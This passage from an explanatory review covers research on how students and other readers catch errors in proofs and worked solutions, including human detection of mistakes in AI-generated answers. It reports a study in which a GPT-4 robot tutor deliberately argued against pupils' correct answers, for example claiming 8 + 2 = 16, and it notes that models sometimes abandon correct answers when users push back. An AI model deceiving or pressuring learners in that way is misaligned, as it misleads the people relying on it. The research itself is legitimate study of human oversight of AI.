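The first reader could have checked the multiplication in this line and moved on, but to answer the third question they have to use what they know about discounts. The second reader answers the same questions in good faith and ends up with a reason to believe the error is correct.

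### What the training changed

Hodds and colleagues ran three experiments at Loughborough University. In each, a comparison group spent a similar amount of time on an unrelated text. Everyone then read a proof and took a comprehension test.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Comparison group read about | Trained students' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, individual sessions | 76 | The history of right-angled triangles | 18.2 points against 14.2, out of 28 |
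| 2, with eye tracking | 28 | The history of right-angled triangles | 7.56 points against 5.56, out of 10 |
| 3, in lectures | 107 | Time management | 0.41 standard deviations at once, 0.35 after 20 days |

The advantage in the first experiment was 0.95 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained student would outscore an untrained one about 75% of the time. In the lectures, the figure would be about 61% right after the training and 60% after 20 days, when students read a different proof. The lecture results are a better guide to what a teacher could expect, because students there worked through a booklet on their own for 15 minutes, whereas trained students in the first experiment also had to use the technique aloud on the proof before the test.

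The training changed how students read as well as how they scored. In the first experiment, trained students gave an average of 11.5 explanations while commenting on the proof, compared with 5.8 in the other group. An average of 6.0 of these explanations drew on a definition or theorem the proof didn't state, often supplying an unwritten warrant, compared with 3.2 in the other group. In the eye-tracking experiment, trained students looked at each point for longer (301 milliseconds compared with 276) and moved their eyes between lines more often, even after the researchers allowed for total reading time. Mathematicians in the earlier Loughborough study had also moved between lines more often than students.

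None of the three experiments measured validation, because students read proofs of true theorems and answered questions about them without having to decide whether the proofs were valid. Some questions came close to checking a step. One proof defines a number M by adding 3 to the product 4p₂p₃…pₙ, and students had to explain why 3 does not divide M if it does not divide the product. (If 3 divided M, it would also divide M − 3, which is the product.) A student who can answer this has found a warrant, but already knew that a good one existed. In the article's appendix, another of the proofs has an expression that mistakenly contains 4a instead of 4j. If the students' copies had the same mistake, recording who noticed it would have been a small test of unprompted checking.

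Better comprehension could well lead to better error detection, since both require readers to look for warrants. But a reader who has to explain why a line holds may assume that it does. In the student argument that goes from n × n = 3x straight to "3 divides n", a reader who knows the right theorem about primes can supply it and move on, even if the author had a false rule in mind. Trained students also made fewer remarks like "How is this true?" This may mean that they had settled their doubts when the proof was correct, but such a remark about a flawed proof could be the first sign that a reader has noticed the flaw.

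To test whether the training helps readers catch errors, researchers would need to give trained and untrained readers a mix of flawed and correct arguments and ask them to name the first wrong step in each argument they reject.

Experiments with other material suggest that self-explanation helps many learners, with some limits. Hodds and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Rittle-Johnson in which explaining helped children aged roughly 8 to 11 solve unfamiliar equations more accurately, both immediately and later. But Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) found that prompts to explain added nothing when children were also taught the underlying concept. Renkl (2002) argued that learners' explanations are often faulty, and proposed that learners explain as much as they can but also have access to an expert's explanation.

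Giving readers the explanations from the start may be less effective. In a 2010 study, students worked with either a plain written proof or an "e-Proof", in which a recorded voice explains each part while the screen highlights it. Those who used the e-Proof remembered less later. Roy, Alcock and Inglis, who ran the study, suggested that the commentary reduced students' need to work out explanations for themselves.

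### Practising on other people's errors

Self-explanation training teaches a way of reading that isn't specific to any topic. Erroneous examples teach pupils about particular mistakes, so they may help readers who share a misconception. Most trials have measured whether pupils get better at solving problems, not at finding errors.

Barbieri and Booth's 2020 trial was one of the better controlled. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, describe how the researchers randomly assigned 206 American algebra pupils, within their own classes, to four kinds of practice:

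- solving problems, with no examples
- explaining correct solutions
- studying correct solutions and answering questions about a mistake someone might make
- explaining the errors in incorrect solutions

All three groups that studied examples did better than the problem solvers on a test of algebra concepts. Only the pupils who explained actual errors also did better than the problem solvers at solving equations. They did not differ significantly from the other two example groups, so their method isn't clearly better than the other two.

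Barbieri and Silla then looked at what the pupils wrote during practice. Pupils in all three example groups made fewer of the errors the materials targeted, and this statistically accounted for their better scores on concepts. Those who studied incorrect solutions also wrote more about the principles behind the procedures, which statistically accounted for their advantage over the other example groups in solving equations. This fits the idea that errors draw attention to why a procedure works. However, the researchers did not randomly assign pupils to write better explanations, so pupils who wrote them may have differed in other ways.

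Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) compared pupils who studied both correct and incorrect solutions to decimal problems with pupils who studied only correct ones. A pupil who thinks 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7 might see that claim beside a correct comparison on a number line. According to Barbieri and Silla, studying both reduced misconceptions and improved conceptual and procedural knowledge.

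Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) used a computer tutor to teach decimals to pupils aged 11 to 13. The benefits lasted longer for pupils who had studied incorrect examples than for those who had only solved problems. A test on the last day of a lesson could therefore underestimate the benefit of incorrect examples. But a lasting gain in decimals doesn't show whether pupils would notice a wrong decimal in someone else's work.

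### When pupils have to find the error themselves

In many trials, researchers tell pupils which examples are wrong. This suits beginners, since novices in Große and Renkl's study did better when errors were highlighted, but it means pupils don't have to notice for themselves that something is wrong.

In *Analysing The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Third-Grade Students' Problem-Solving Proficiency*, García Olivares, del Olmo-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) worked with 85 Spanish children aged 8 and 9 over six weekly sessions. Two classes read examples that might contain errors, and had to find and fix any errors before solving a similar problem. The researchers included some correct examples so that the children would not assume that every example was wrong. Two other classes read only correct examples and knew that they were correct.

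Afterwards, the children who had looked for errors scored higher on word problems, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. A week after each session, these children had also received solutions with the errors highlighted and had to write what they had learned. This follow-up, rather than the search itself, may explain much of the difference, particularly for children who had missed the errors. The final test consisted of problems to solve, so it didn't measure how well the children could find errors.

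Physics teachers use a similar exercise, called troubleshooting, in which students identify, explain and correct the mistakes in a solution. In a 2006 study by Yerushalmi and Polingher, one group of high school students did this with statements by fictional students, and another with errors that students had made in earlier exams. Most students correctly identified the errors in the fictional students' statements, but very few correctly identified the errors from real exams.

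Barbieri, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of worked examples on student learning and error anticipation*, support teaching with invented errors because a teacher can design them around an important misconception. But invented errors may stand out because each is meant to illustrate a single idea, while a real student may combine a misconception with a copying slip and unclear writing. Students who are good at finding invented errors in class may therefore still have difficulty with a solution whose errors nobody planned.

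### Do pupils get better at spotting errors?

Heemsoth and Heinze's 2014 study of fractions came closer than most to measuring how well novices locate errors. Sixth-graders studied either incorrect or correct examples, then took a multiple-choice test on which step of a solution was wrong. Those who had studied incorrect examples improved more. Pupils knew from the question that there was an error, but the test is still more direct evidence of error-finding than a test of solving problems. In Chen and colleagues' small experiment with database queries, the novices who studied errors also improved much more at correcting faulty solutions.

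Barbieri, Booth and colleagues tested whether pupils could predict errors. Four algebra classes (75 pupils) used a workbook for about two months. In two of the classes, worked examples replaced around half of the practice problems. Some examples were correct, some were incomplete, and some were incorrect and marked as such. Before and after using the workbook, pupils named two mistakes that a younger pupil might make in solving 5x − 2 = 8, such as subtracting 2 from both sides instead of adding it. Vague answers like "putting random numbers" didn't count as specific errors.

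| Measure | Workbook with examples, before and after | Ordinary workbook, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the algebra tests | 42%, 57% | 40%, 46% |
| Specific errors named | 0.78, 1.57 | 1.11, 1.45 |
| Different kinds of specific error named | 0.70, 1.46 | 1.03, 1.32 |

Pupils with the examples improved significantly more on the algebra tests and in the variety of errors they named, but their greater improvement in the number of errors named fell just short of significance. Their final scores for naming errors were only slightly higher than the other group's, so much of their greater improvement came from starting lower. The error-naming measure was based on a single question, and the researchers assigned the workbooks to whole classes rather than individual pupils.

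Pupils who named more specific errors also tended to solve equations better, with a correlation of 0.42 at the end. But predicting an error is different from noticing one. Knowing the common mistakes gives readers something to look for, but it can also lead them to see a mistake that isn't there, as with the undergraduate who "recognised" her own false start in someone else's proof.

### Raising the standard of proof

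Some readers need to learn what an argument must achieve before they can judge it. Stylianides and Stylianides (2009) designed teaching to help trainee teachers move from relying on examples to expecting a proof. One way to do this is to let students trust a pattern and then show them where it fails. If they join every pair of dots on a circle with a straight line, one, two, three, four and five dots give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six dots give at most 31, though most people expect 32.

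A student who has wrongly trusted one pattern has good reason to distrust the next. But many trainees may already know that examples have limits. Hodds and colleagues report that Stylianides and Stylianides found this awareness among their trainees, much as Healy and Hoyles did among school pupils. If so, the teaching may help mainly by getting students to apply a standard they already accept.

Students who come to distrust examples can also become too trusting of arguments that look deductive. Hodds and colleagues report that Segal found this among first-year undergraduates, who became less inclined during the year to accept examples as proof but more willing to accept arguments that used general notation and looked deductive. They became more willing to accept both a valid argument of this kind and an invalid one. A course that warns students about examples should also give them flawed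 deductions to judge.

Inquiry-based courses, in which students spend much time developing and criticising arguments, might provide this practice. In the proof test run by the Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics, the 14 students from such courses were slightly better at judging validity than the ten from other courses. Depending on the argument, 79% to 86% of the inquiry-based students called a valid argument a proof, compared with 60% to 90% of the others. The inquiry-based students also more often recognised that a number theory argument with an invalid structure wasn't a proof. Both groups rejected a calculus argument that relied on how a graph looked.

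These differences were not consistent across similar problems. With groups this small, one student changing their answer would shift the percentages by seven or ten points. Students who take inquiry-based courses may also differ from other students before they start. The comparison is a reason to test whether such courses improve error detection, but it can't show that they do.

### Checks that avoid the derivation

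A reader who can't follow the steps may still be able to test the answer by estimating it before reading the solution. A rough estimate catches large errors but misses small ones. If the shirt must have cost more than $80, the reader can rule out an original price of $64 but not $96. In LaCour and colleagues' calculator experiments, students were more suspicious of answers that were far too large than of answers that were 15% too large. The researchers did not ask anyone to estimate first, so the results show which errors an estimate might expose, but not how much telling students to estimate would help.

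Putting the answer back into the problem is more exact, and taking 20% off $96 is enough to rule that answer out. The reader has to use the problem's original wording, because the faulty solution amounts to the equation x − 0.2 × 80 = 80, which x = 96 satisfies. Substituting into that equation would make the wrong answer look correct. Substitution also misses incomplete answers, such as x = 3 for x² = 9.

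The case for substitution rests mainly on arithmetic, because $96 will fail a correct test no matter who carries it out. An experiment could show how many novices choose the right test when told to substitute, and how many keep substituting afterwards without a reminder.

A reader can also try the problem before looking at the solution. The only two of Selden and Selden's students who recognised that one argument was for the converse had already proved the theorem themselves. This suggests that trying the problem first may help, but all eight students had attempted a proof, and the two who succeeded may have been better at mathematics. To test the method, researchers could randomly assign readers either to attempt the problem first or to spend the same time rereading the solution.

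How much it helps to attempt the problem depends on the reader's ability. Suppose one solution in ten is wrong, and the reader is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the author did. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same answer a quarter of the time.

| How often the reader solves such problems correctly | Chance the solution is wrong if the answers agree | Chance it is wrong if they disagree |
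|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 52% |
| 40% | 4% | 14% |

When the stronger reader gets a different answer from the solution's, that is a good reason to check the solution closely. When the weaker reader disagrees, the reader's own answer is usually wrong, although agreement is still somewhat reassuring. Agreement can stop being reassuring if a common misconception leads the reader and the author to the same wrong answer. If this happens three-quarters of the time when both are wrong, the solution has an 11% chance of being wrong when they agree, slightly higher than before the reader tried the problem.

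## How often people catch errors in AI solutions

Trying a problem before reading its solution helps most when the reader can already solve it, but many people turn to an AI system because they can't solve the problem. Two recent studies measured how often people catch an AI system's errors and found very different results. In one, learners using a statistics chatbot reported about 15% of its errors. In the other, engineering students rejected 92% of the flawed solutions they were asked to judge.

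### Learning statistics from a faulty chatbot

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot in an online introductory statistics course, having programmed it to make specific factual errors about the course topics. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search the web. The researchers told them to report any problem in a response by clicking a button below it, and paid a small bonus for reports.

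The main figures come from Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of about 35 percentage points is hard to explain without the errors.

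For example, a learner might ask a chatbot what a 95% confidence interval is and be told that it is the range containing 95% of the data. It is actually a range calculated by a method that captures the true value, such as the average of a whole population, in 95% of samples. The learner could find the mistake within a minute by checking a textbook, but would have to decide to check.

Some participants saw no need to check a response unless it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a reasonable rule for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may see no conflict even when the response is wrong. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

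Non-native English speakers and people with less experience with chatbots were less likely to report the errors. The errors reduced accuracy on the practice problems more for women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics.

The 15% figure is a kind of hit rate, but the release doesn't include a false alarm rate. Learners' d′ would be about 1.3 if they also reported 1% of correct responses, and about 0.2 if they reported 10%.

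### Judging four solutions by GPT-5.1

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, first looked for errors that OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 makes without being prompted to. They gave it screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of basic physics, repeating each question 100 times. It answered correctly in 76% of attempts at the mechanics questions and 57% of attempts at the electricity and magnetism questions. On some questions it chose the same wrong answer nearly every time.

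The researchers put two of these repeated errors in an online survey, along with two correct solutions. Each solution gave the model's choice and a brief rationale. The 38 engineering students who completed the survey had all taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the two subjects. They said whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence.

| Solution | Students who rejected it | Students who accepted it |
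|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, flawed | 36 | 2 |
| Electricity and magnetism, flawed | 34 | 4 |
| Mechanics, correct | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism, correct | 12 | 26 |

Students rejected flawed solutions in 70 of 76 judgments (a hit rate of 92%) and correct ones in 16 of 76 (a false alarm rate of 21%). That gives a d′ of about 2.2, compared with 0.4 for the Loughborough undergraduates who judged short proofs, if the disputed argument is counted as flawed. The bias, c, is about −0.3, which means students leaned slightly towards answering "flawed". Deutsch and Oca write in places that students were worse at rejecting flawed solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the counts show the opposite.

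Most students were highly confident, whether their verdicts were right or wrong. Several of the six acceptances of flawed solutions came with high confidence.

Deutsch and Oca also compared each student's number of correct verdicts with their answers to background questions. More frequent users of AI tools tended to give fewer correct verdicts (rank correlation −0.364, p = .025). So did students who were more confident that they could detect AI errors, but this correlation was not statistically significant (−0.301, p = .066). With only 38 students, the first result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to almost zero. Students also averaged 3.4 correct verdicts out of four, which left little room for differences between them.

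Frequent AI users' lower total scores also don't establish that they accept errors more readily, because the score counts rejecting a correct solution the same as accepting a wrong one. Of the 22 wrong verdicts in the study, 16 were rejections of correct solutions, and these may account for most of the difference in frequent users' scores.

Some kinds of experience seem to help people catch errors, though someone can use an AI tool every day without learning where it tends to go wrong. In Li and colleagues' study, people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people who used a chatbot to search for information. When its first answer was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to end up with the right answer (p = .012), and people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to (p = .028).

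### Comparing answers instead of reading

The engineering students may not have needed to examine the solutions. Each question had five answer choices, so a student could solve it and check whether the model had chosen the same answer.

Suppose every student accepted a solution only when its answer matched their own, and chose the right answer 79% of the time. They would then accept 79% of correct solutions, which is the rate in the study. They would reject a flawed solution whenever their own answer was right, and about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong, because only one of the four wrong choices would match the model's. In total, they would reject 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.75, or about 95%, of flawed solutions, close to the 92% that Deutsch and Oca found.

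This fit doesn't prove the students worked this way, since a few verdicts on four questions could have other explanations. But it shows that a high hit rate doesn't require finding a fault in the model's reasoning. It also offers another explanation for why the students leaned towards "flawed", which Deutsch and Oca suggest may reflect caution about AI. A student who gets the wrong answer will always disagree with a correct solution, which counts as a mistake, and will usually disagree with a flawed one too, which counts as a success.

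The survey had no question about which step was faulty, but the solutions were so short that such a question would have been less informative than for a long derivation.

### Why the two results differ

In the physics troubleshooting study, students found invented errors much more easily than real ones. But here the planted errors were the ones that people missed, so a similar difference between planted and natural errors would make the gap between the two studies harder to explain.

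The two groups also had different tasks. Deutsch and Oca asked students for a verdict on every solution, and their survey had already asked how confident the students were of detecting AI errors. Li and colleagues gave learners a general instruction to report problems, but the learners' main task was to solve practice questions, and they had to decide for themselves when to check a response. Their checking was therefore somewhere between prompted and unprompted.

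Some learners may also have noticed errors without pressing the button. A learner who doubts a response may ignore it and move on, especially if they aren't sure enough to say it is wrong. The practice scores give a rough idea of how many learners this could involve. Suppose that learners who were misled by an error got every affected problem wrong, and the rest scored about 63%, the same as the group without errors. Around 44% of learners would then have to have avoided being misled for the average to be about 28%.

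Some of those people may have noticed the error without reporting it. Others may have solved the problem without relying on the chatbot's response, so 44% isn't an estimate of the noticing rate. Learners who noticed an error but couldn't find the right answer would also complicate the calculation. Still, if nearly everyone had noticed the errors, as the engineering students did, the errors would probably have lowered practice scores much less.

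Other studies support the idea that people don't always act on what they notice. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a randomised trial of AI feedback in mathematics by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, learners rated the feedback as less useful when it contained more errors. Their learning gains didn't show the same decline, so AI errors may not always harm learning as much as they did in the statistics course.

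In *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gap between noticing an error and acting on it. In two Tanzanian schools, a robot running GPT-4 helped 54 pupils (average age 12.7) solve difficult exam problems. It then asked them four easy questions and argued against their correct answers. For example, it claimed that 8 + 2 = 16 because two eights make 16.

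On a written test beforehand, 94% of the pupils had answered all four similar questions correctly. Yet about 24% of them gave up at least one correct answer for the robot's wrong one. In interviews, most pupils said they had recognized the deception, and many took it as a test. Those who changed their answers said they suppressed their doubts because the robot had been right about the hard problems. Some pupils may have remembered being more suspicious than they were, but counting changed answers or button presses alone could not have revealed their doubts.

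The studies also differed in what their participants knew. Li and colleagues' learners were studying the material for the first time or returning to an introductory course, whereas the engineering students had taken relevant coursework. An earlier study, *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), allows a comparison of how the same people judged familiar and unfamiliar questions. In it, 102 first- and second-year physics students rated four responses to each of three questions. All the responses from ChatGPT were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

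The students rated the correct sample solution highest for the easy and medium questions, on rolling motion and waves. On the hardest question, about fluid dynamics, which most of them had never seen, they rated one of ChatGPT's responses as highly as the sample solution. The questions differed in difficulty as well as familiarity, but the result suggests that the same students can recognise better physics in one topic but not in another.

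How often people catch an error also depends on the kind of error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), an article on AI feedback in statistics courses, reports an earlier finding that students have particular difficulty when feedback says their wrong answer is right. Such feedback agrees with what the student already believes, so they feel no conflict that would make them question it. Many learners in the statistics course checked only when they felt a conflict, so they would be especially likely to miss this kind of error.

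Neither study separated these explanations. To test them, researchers could give the same chatbot responses to learners with and without prior coursework. Half of each group would judge whether each response was correct, while the other half would only use the responses to solve problems. Removing the answer choices for some participants would show how much comparing answer letters had helped.

### Primary pupils and a robot tutor

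In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong* (Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, 2024), a robot at a primary school in England gave 77 pupils ChatGPT's answers to mathematics questions from the Year 3 curriculum. The pupils were in Years 3 to 5, aged roughly 7 to 11. The researchers asked the children to judge every answer and recorded whether each child had solved the question first. The answers came from GPT-3.5, an older model that had given a wrong answer or explanation for 13 of the 29 questions the researchers tried.

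Each pupil saw 20 questions, of which the robot answered ten correctly and ten incorrectly. For each question, pupils wrote down their own answer, listened to the robot's answer, then rated the robot's answer on a scale of five faces. They judged 72% of the wrong answers to be wrong and 76.5% of the correct answers to be right. They could also remain undecided, so their false alarm rate was below 23.5% and their d′ was at least about 1.3.

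The article compares the 72% with 81% among pupils who had solved the question. But the 72% includes those pupils, so a better comparison would use the counts in the article's chart.

| Pupil's own answer | Times pupils called the robot's wrong answer wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 176 of 217 | 81% |
| Incorrect | 156 of 243 | 64% |

Pupils who solved the question were more likely to spot the error. Solving it may have helped them do so, but pupils who were better at mathematics would probably have done better at both tasks anyway.

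The 64% is surprisingly high for pupils who didn't have the right answer. They may have just noticed that the robot's answer differed from their own. Four of the 13 faulty responses had a right answer but a wrong explanation, which comparing answers would not reveal. These four were probably among the responses that the researchers classed separately as partly correct, and pupils called fewer than half of that group wrong.

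The classroom activity also made errors unusually easy to suspect. The robot apologised and gave the correct answer after each faulty response, so pupils soon learned that it often made mistakes. Up to 20 pupils took part at once, and they may have influenced one another. Ratings from the same pupil or session aren't independent, so the test results are less certain than such small p-values would normally indicate.

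Year 5 pupils were no better at checking than Year 3 pupils. Helal and colleagues suggest that the older ones may have been following a different curriculum, or that the novelty of the robot distracted them.

### Results from 2023

ChatGPT made errors much more often in early studies than a recent model would. *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023) asked physics students to solve problems with ChatGPT's help. The students rated 47% of its answers as correct, while experts rated only about 22% as correct.

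The article's "false-positive rate" of 57% makes sense if it means that 57% of the answers that students believed were wrong. The article describes it as the share of all answers that students believed but experts rejected, which is impossible because students believed only 47% of all answers. On the first reading, students believed about a third of the wrong answers and over 90% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Most of the answers they believed were still wrong because ChatGPT made so many mistakes.

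*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. In a smaller user study, participants overlooked misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones in 35% of cases, partly because ChatGPT's were comprehensive and well written.

Both studies show that people missed many errors when errors were common. They don't give a reliable estimate of how often people catch errors from current systems, which make fewer mistakes and may make different kinds.

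### Checking newer systems without a request

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. But respondents can't know how many errors they missed, and someone who checks an occasional date may not check a chain of reasoning.

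*Beyond Correctness* (2026), an unrelated study despite its title, looked at what novice software engineering students did while working with AI. Over 962 turns of interaction, the students reported intervening 172 times. Only 29 of these interventions concerned correctness. In 128, the output didn't suit the task, for instance because it lacked details about the student's project. (Some interventions involved both problems.)

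Students questioned correctness in about 3% of turns. They may have missed many errors, the AI may have made few, or students may not have reported every correction. Without an independent count of the errors, we can't tell what share of them students caught. The study does show that people can actively supervise an AI system mostly by making its output more useful, while doing little to check whether it is true.

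In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students likewise described catching errors that were easy to verify, such as references that didn't exist. Computer engineering students most often caught errors in coding and technical topics, where they had some expertise. The article's conclusion that flawed reasoning in unfamiliar subjects goes unnoticed is plausible, but it also relies on self-reports.

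Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, put bugs into otherwise correct AI-written code. The 917 students in an introductory programming course could run automatic tests, whose failures showed that something was wrong. After these failures, students more often edited the code directly and more often succeeded on their next attempt than after failures caused by their own unclear prompts. These results concern finding and repairing an error that students already knew existed, so they don't show how often students would notice one on their own.

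### If one solution in 20 is flawed

Half of the solutions in Deutsch and Oca's survey were flawed. To see what the engineering students' rates would mean with a more reliable AI system, suppose only 5% of its solutions are wrong. Out of 1,000 solutions, 50 would be flawed and 950 correct.

1. At a hit rate of 92%, the students reject 46 of the flawed solutions and accept four.
2. At a false alarm rate of 21%, they reject 200 of the correct solutions and accept 750.
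3. Of the 246 solutions they reject, 46 are really flawed, or 19%.
4. Of the 754 they accept, four are flawed, or about 0.5%.

In the survey, 81% of rejections were justified. But with errors this rare, most rejections would be mistaken, as most of Ben's were when he checked a textbook. Arguing with the AI system isn't a reliable way to find out which rejections are mistaken, because models sometimes change a correct answer when a user disagrees.

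The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The last row shows the most favourable case for learners' reports, in which the reporting rate from the statistics course is their hit rate and they never report a correct response.

| Readers' rates | Flawed solutions rejected (of 50) | Correct solutions rejected (of 950) | Share of rejected solutions that are flawed | Share of accepted solutions that are flawed |
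|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering students | 46 | 200 | 19% | 0.5% |
| Same sensitivity, threshold one standard deviation higher | 33 | 34 | 49% | 1.8% |
| Loughborough undergraduates judging proofs | 28 | 371 | 7% | 3.7% |
| Statistics learners, with no false alarms | 7 or 8 | 0 | 100% | 4.3% |

The second row shows what might happen if readers became less suspicious because errors were rare, as people do in visual search when targets are rare. They would raise far fewer false alarms, but the share of accepted solutions that are flawed would more than triple. No one has tested whether engineering students would become less suspicious by this much, or at all.

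In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people did diagram tasks with an AI system that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. The experiment measured reliance, not the ability to find errors, and its lowest error rate was twice the 5% in this calculation. But it gives a reason to doubt that people who rarely see an error will stay as alert as those in a survey about AI errors.

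Harder material could reduce sensitivity itself, as in the third row, where an accepted solution still has a 3.7% chance of being flawed, compared with 5% before checking. The engineering students' results are consistent with this. Their d′ was about 2.9 for the two mechanics solutions but 1.7 for the two on electricity and magnetism, though one flawed and one correct solution on each topic are far too few to be sure of the difference.

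As AI systems improve, they are likely to stop making errors on basic questions that students can answer themselves, so a larger share of their errors would be on problems that students can't solve. Students couldn't catch those errors by comparing the AI's answer with their own.

In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) studied twenty trainee physics teachers in Uruguay. The trainees first tried to calculate the electric field around a charged rod, which requires integral calculus, and twelve didn't reach a consistent result. Each trainee then asked either GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3 Flash for a solution, which happened to be correct, and read it once.

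None of the 20 accepted the solution outright. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something, and four didn't accept it, though not necessarily because they thought it was wrong. The 12 who had failed to solve the problem had trouble following the mathematics. One said they couldn't accept the solution because they didn't know whether the integration steps were correct.

Before seeing the problem, the trainees had written down what they would examine in a classmate's solution, which may have made them more careful than usual. Their caution would keep them from relying on a wrong solution too quickly. But every solution was correct, so the study can't show whether they would have found an error. Those who couldn't follow the integrals would probably have been just as unsure about a flawed solution.

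## How the presentation of an AI solution affects error detection

The trainee physics teachers who couldn't follow the integrals had to judge the solution as the AI system had written it. A developer could instead present the same mathematics as a diagram, in fewer words, or with a second model's objections beside it. Researchers have tested several such changes. Some helped readers find errors, but one made readers faster and more likely to accept wrong answers.

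### The same solutions in four formats

Zhou and colleagues prepared 500 solutions to grade-school word problems, each four to seven steps long. Fifty were correct, and the other 450 contained planted errors of nine types, including wrong calculations, missing steps, confused formulas and faulty unit conversions.

One problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. The floor measures 60 by 120 inches, or 7,200 square inches. A square foot contains 144 square inches, so the answer is 50. A solution with a unit conversion error might show 7,200 divided by 12 instead, which gives 600.

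The researchers used an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to produce each solution in four formats:

- plain text, with the steps in ordinary paragraphs
- stepped text, which shows one step at a time and has buttons for moving back and forth
- code, with each step as a line of simplified program code
- a graph, with quantities in boxes and lines between them for the operations

The last three formats were interactive. They also placed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

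The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates, randomly assigned each to one format, and had them judge ten solutions without a time limit. They excluded four students whose average times were very short or very long.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
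| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Because nine of the ten solutions were flawed, how often people found the faulty step is more informative than how often they judged a solution correctly. Someone who rejected every solution would be right about nine of them, but by picking steps at random would find the faulty one only 14% to 25% of the time.

All three interactive formats led to significantly better verdicts and localisation than plain text. For verdicts, the graph's effect size of 0.51 means that a randomly chosen participant who used it would outscore one who read plain text about three times in four, counting ties as half. Verdicts did not differ significantly among the interactive formats, so the experiment doesn't establish that the graph is the best of them.

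The article gives the same result for the overall comparison of the four groups, H(3) = 13.12 and p = .004, on verdicts, localisation and time. Three different measurements would almost never produce identical statistics, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The figure is least plausible for time, where no pair of formats differed significantly. The separate comparisons with plain text are better evidence for the main finding, because their statistics differ between verdicts and localisation.

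Zhou and colleagues also compared the formats within each error type, found no significant differences, and concluded that the benefits apply across error types. But each participant saw only one error of each type, which leaves about 31 verdicts per type in each format. A difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in a sample this small, so the interactive formats may help much more with some errors than with others.

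### What a graph might reveal

The three interactive formats share so many features that the experiment can't show which ones helped. The participants' opinions don't show this either. Graph users gave the highest ratings for understanding and for ease of finding errors, while code users found their format the most engaging. When asked about seeing one step at a time, 97% of graph users gave neutral or positive ratings, compared with only 57% of code users.

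The $96 solution to the shirt problem suggests one way a graph could help. In plain text, "20% of 80 is 16" looks like a routine calculation. A graph would have a line from a box labelled "sale price: $80" to the box for the discount, and a reader who knows that the shop took the discount off the original price might notice that the line starts in the wrong place. The graph shows which quantity the author used, a part of the warrant that the reader would otherwise have to infer.

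It would not help a reader who thinks discounts apply to the sale price. Most of Zhou and colleagues' undergraduates probably had the knowledge they needed for these problems, so the formats may simply have helped them use it.

The formats might also work less well outside the experiment. Zhou and colleagues first labelled the parts of each solution, including the faulty step, so that all four versions contained the same reasoning. An ordinary chatbot would have to draw the graph without any label marking its error. If it had misread the problem, its summary of the problem could repeat the mistake. It might also correct a faulty step while converting the text, as ChatGPT did when Bastounis and colleagues asked it to translate a faulty proof into Lean.

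### Highlighting facts from the problem

Zhou and colleagues took the idea for their colour coding from highlighted chain of thought, a technique described in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes to reach an answer. In the highlighted version, the model first repeats the question and marks the facts needed to answer it. It then writes a solution and marks where it uses those facts. Each fact has the same colour in both places.

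The researchers tested the highlighting on 63 undergraduate and graduate students. Each student judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading comprehension questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlighting, and the other saw the same answers without it.

| | With highlighting | Without highlighting |
|---|---|---|
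| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 55% | 72% |

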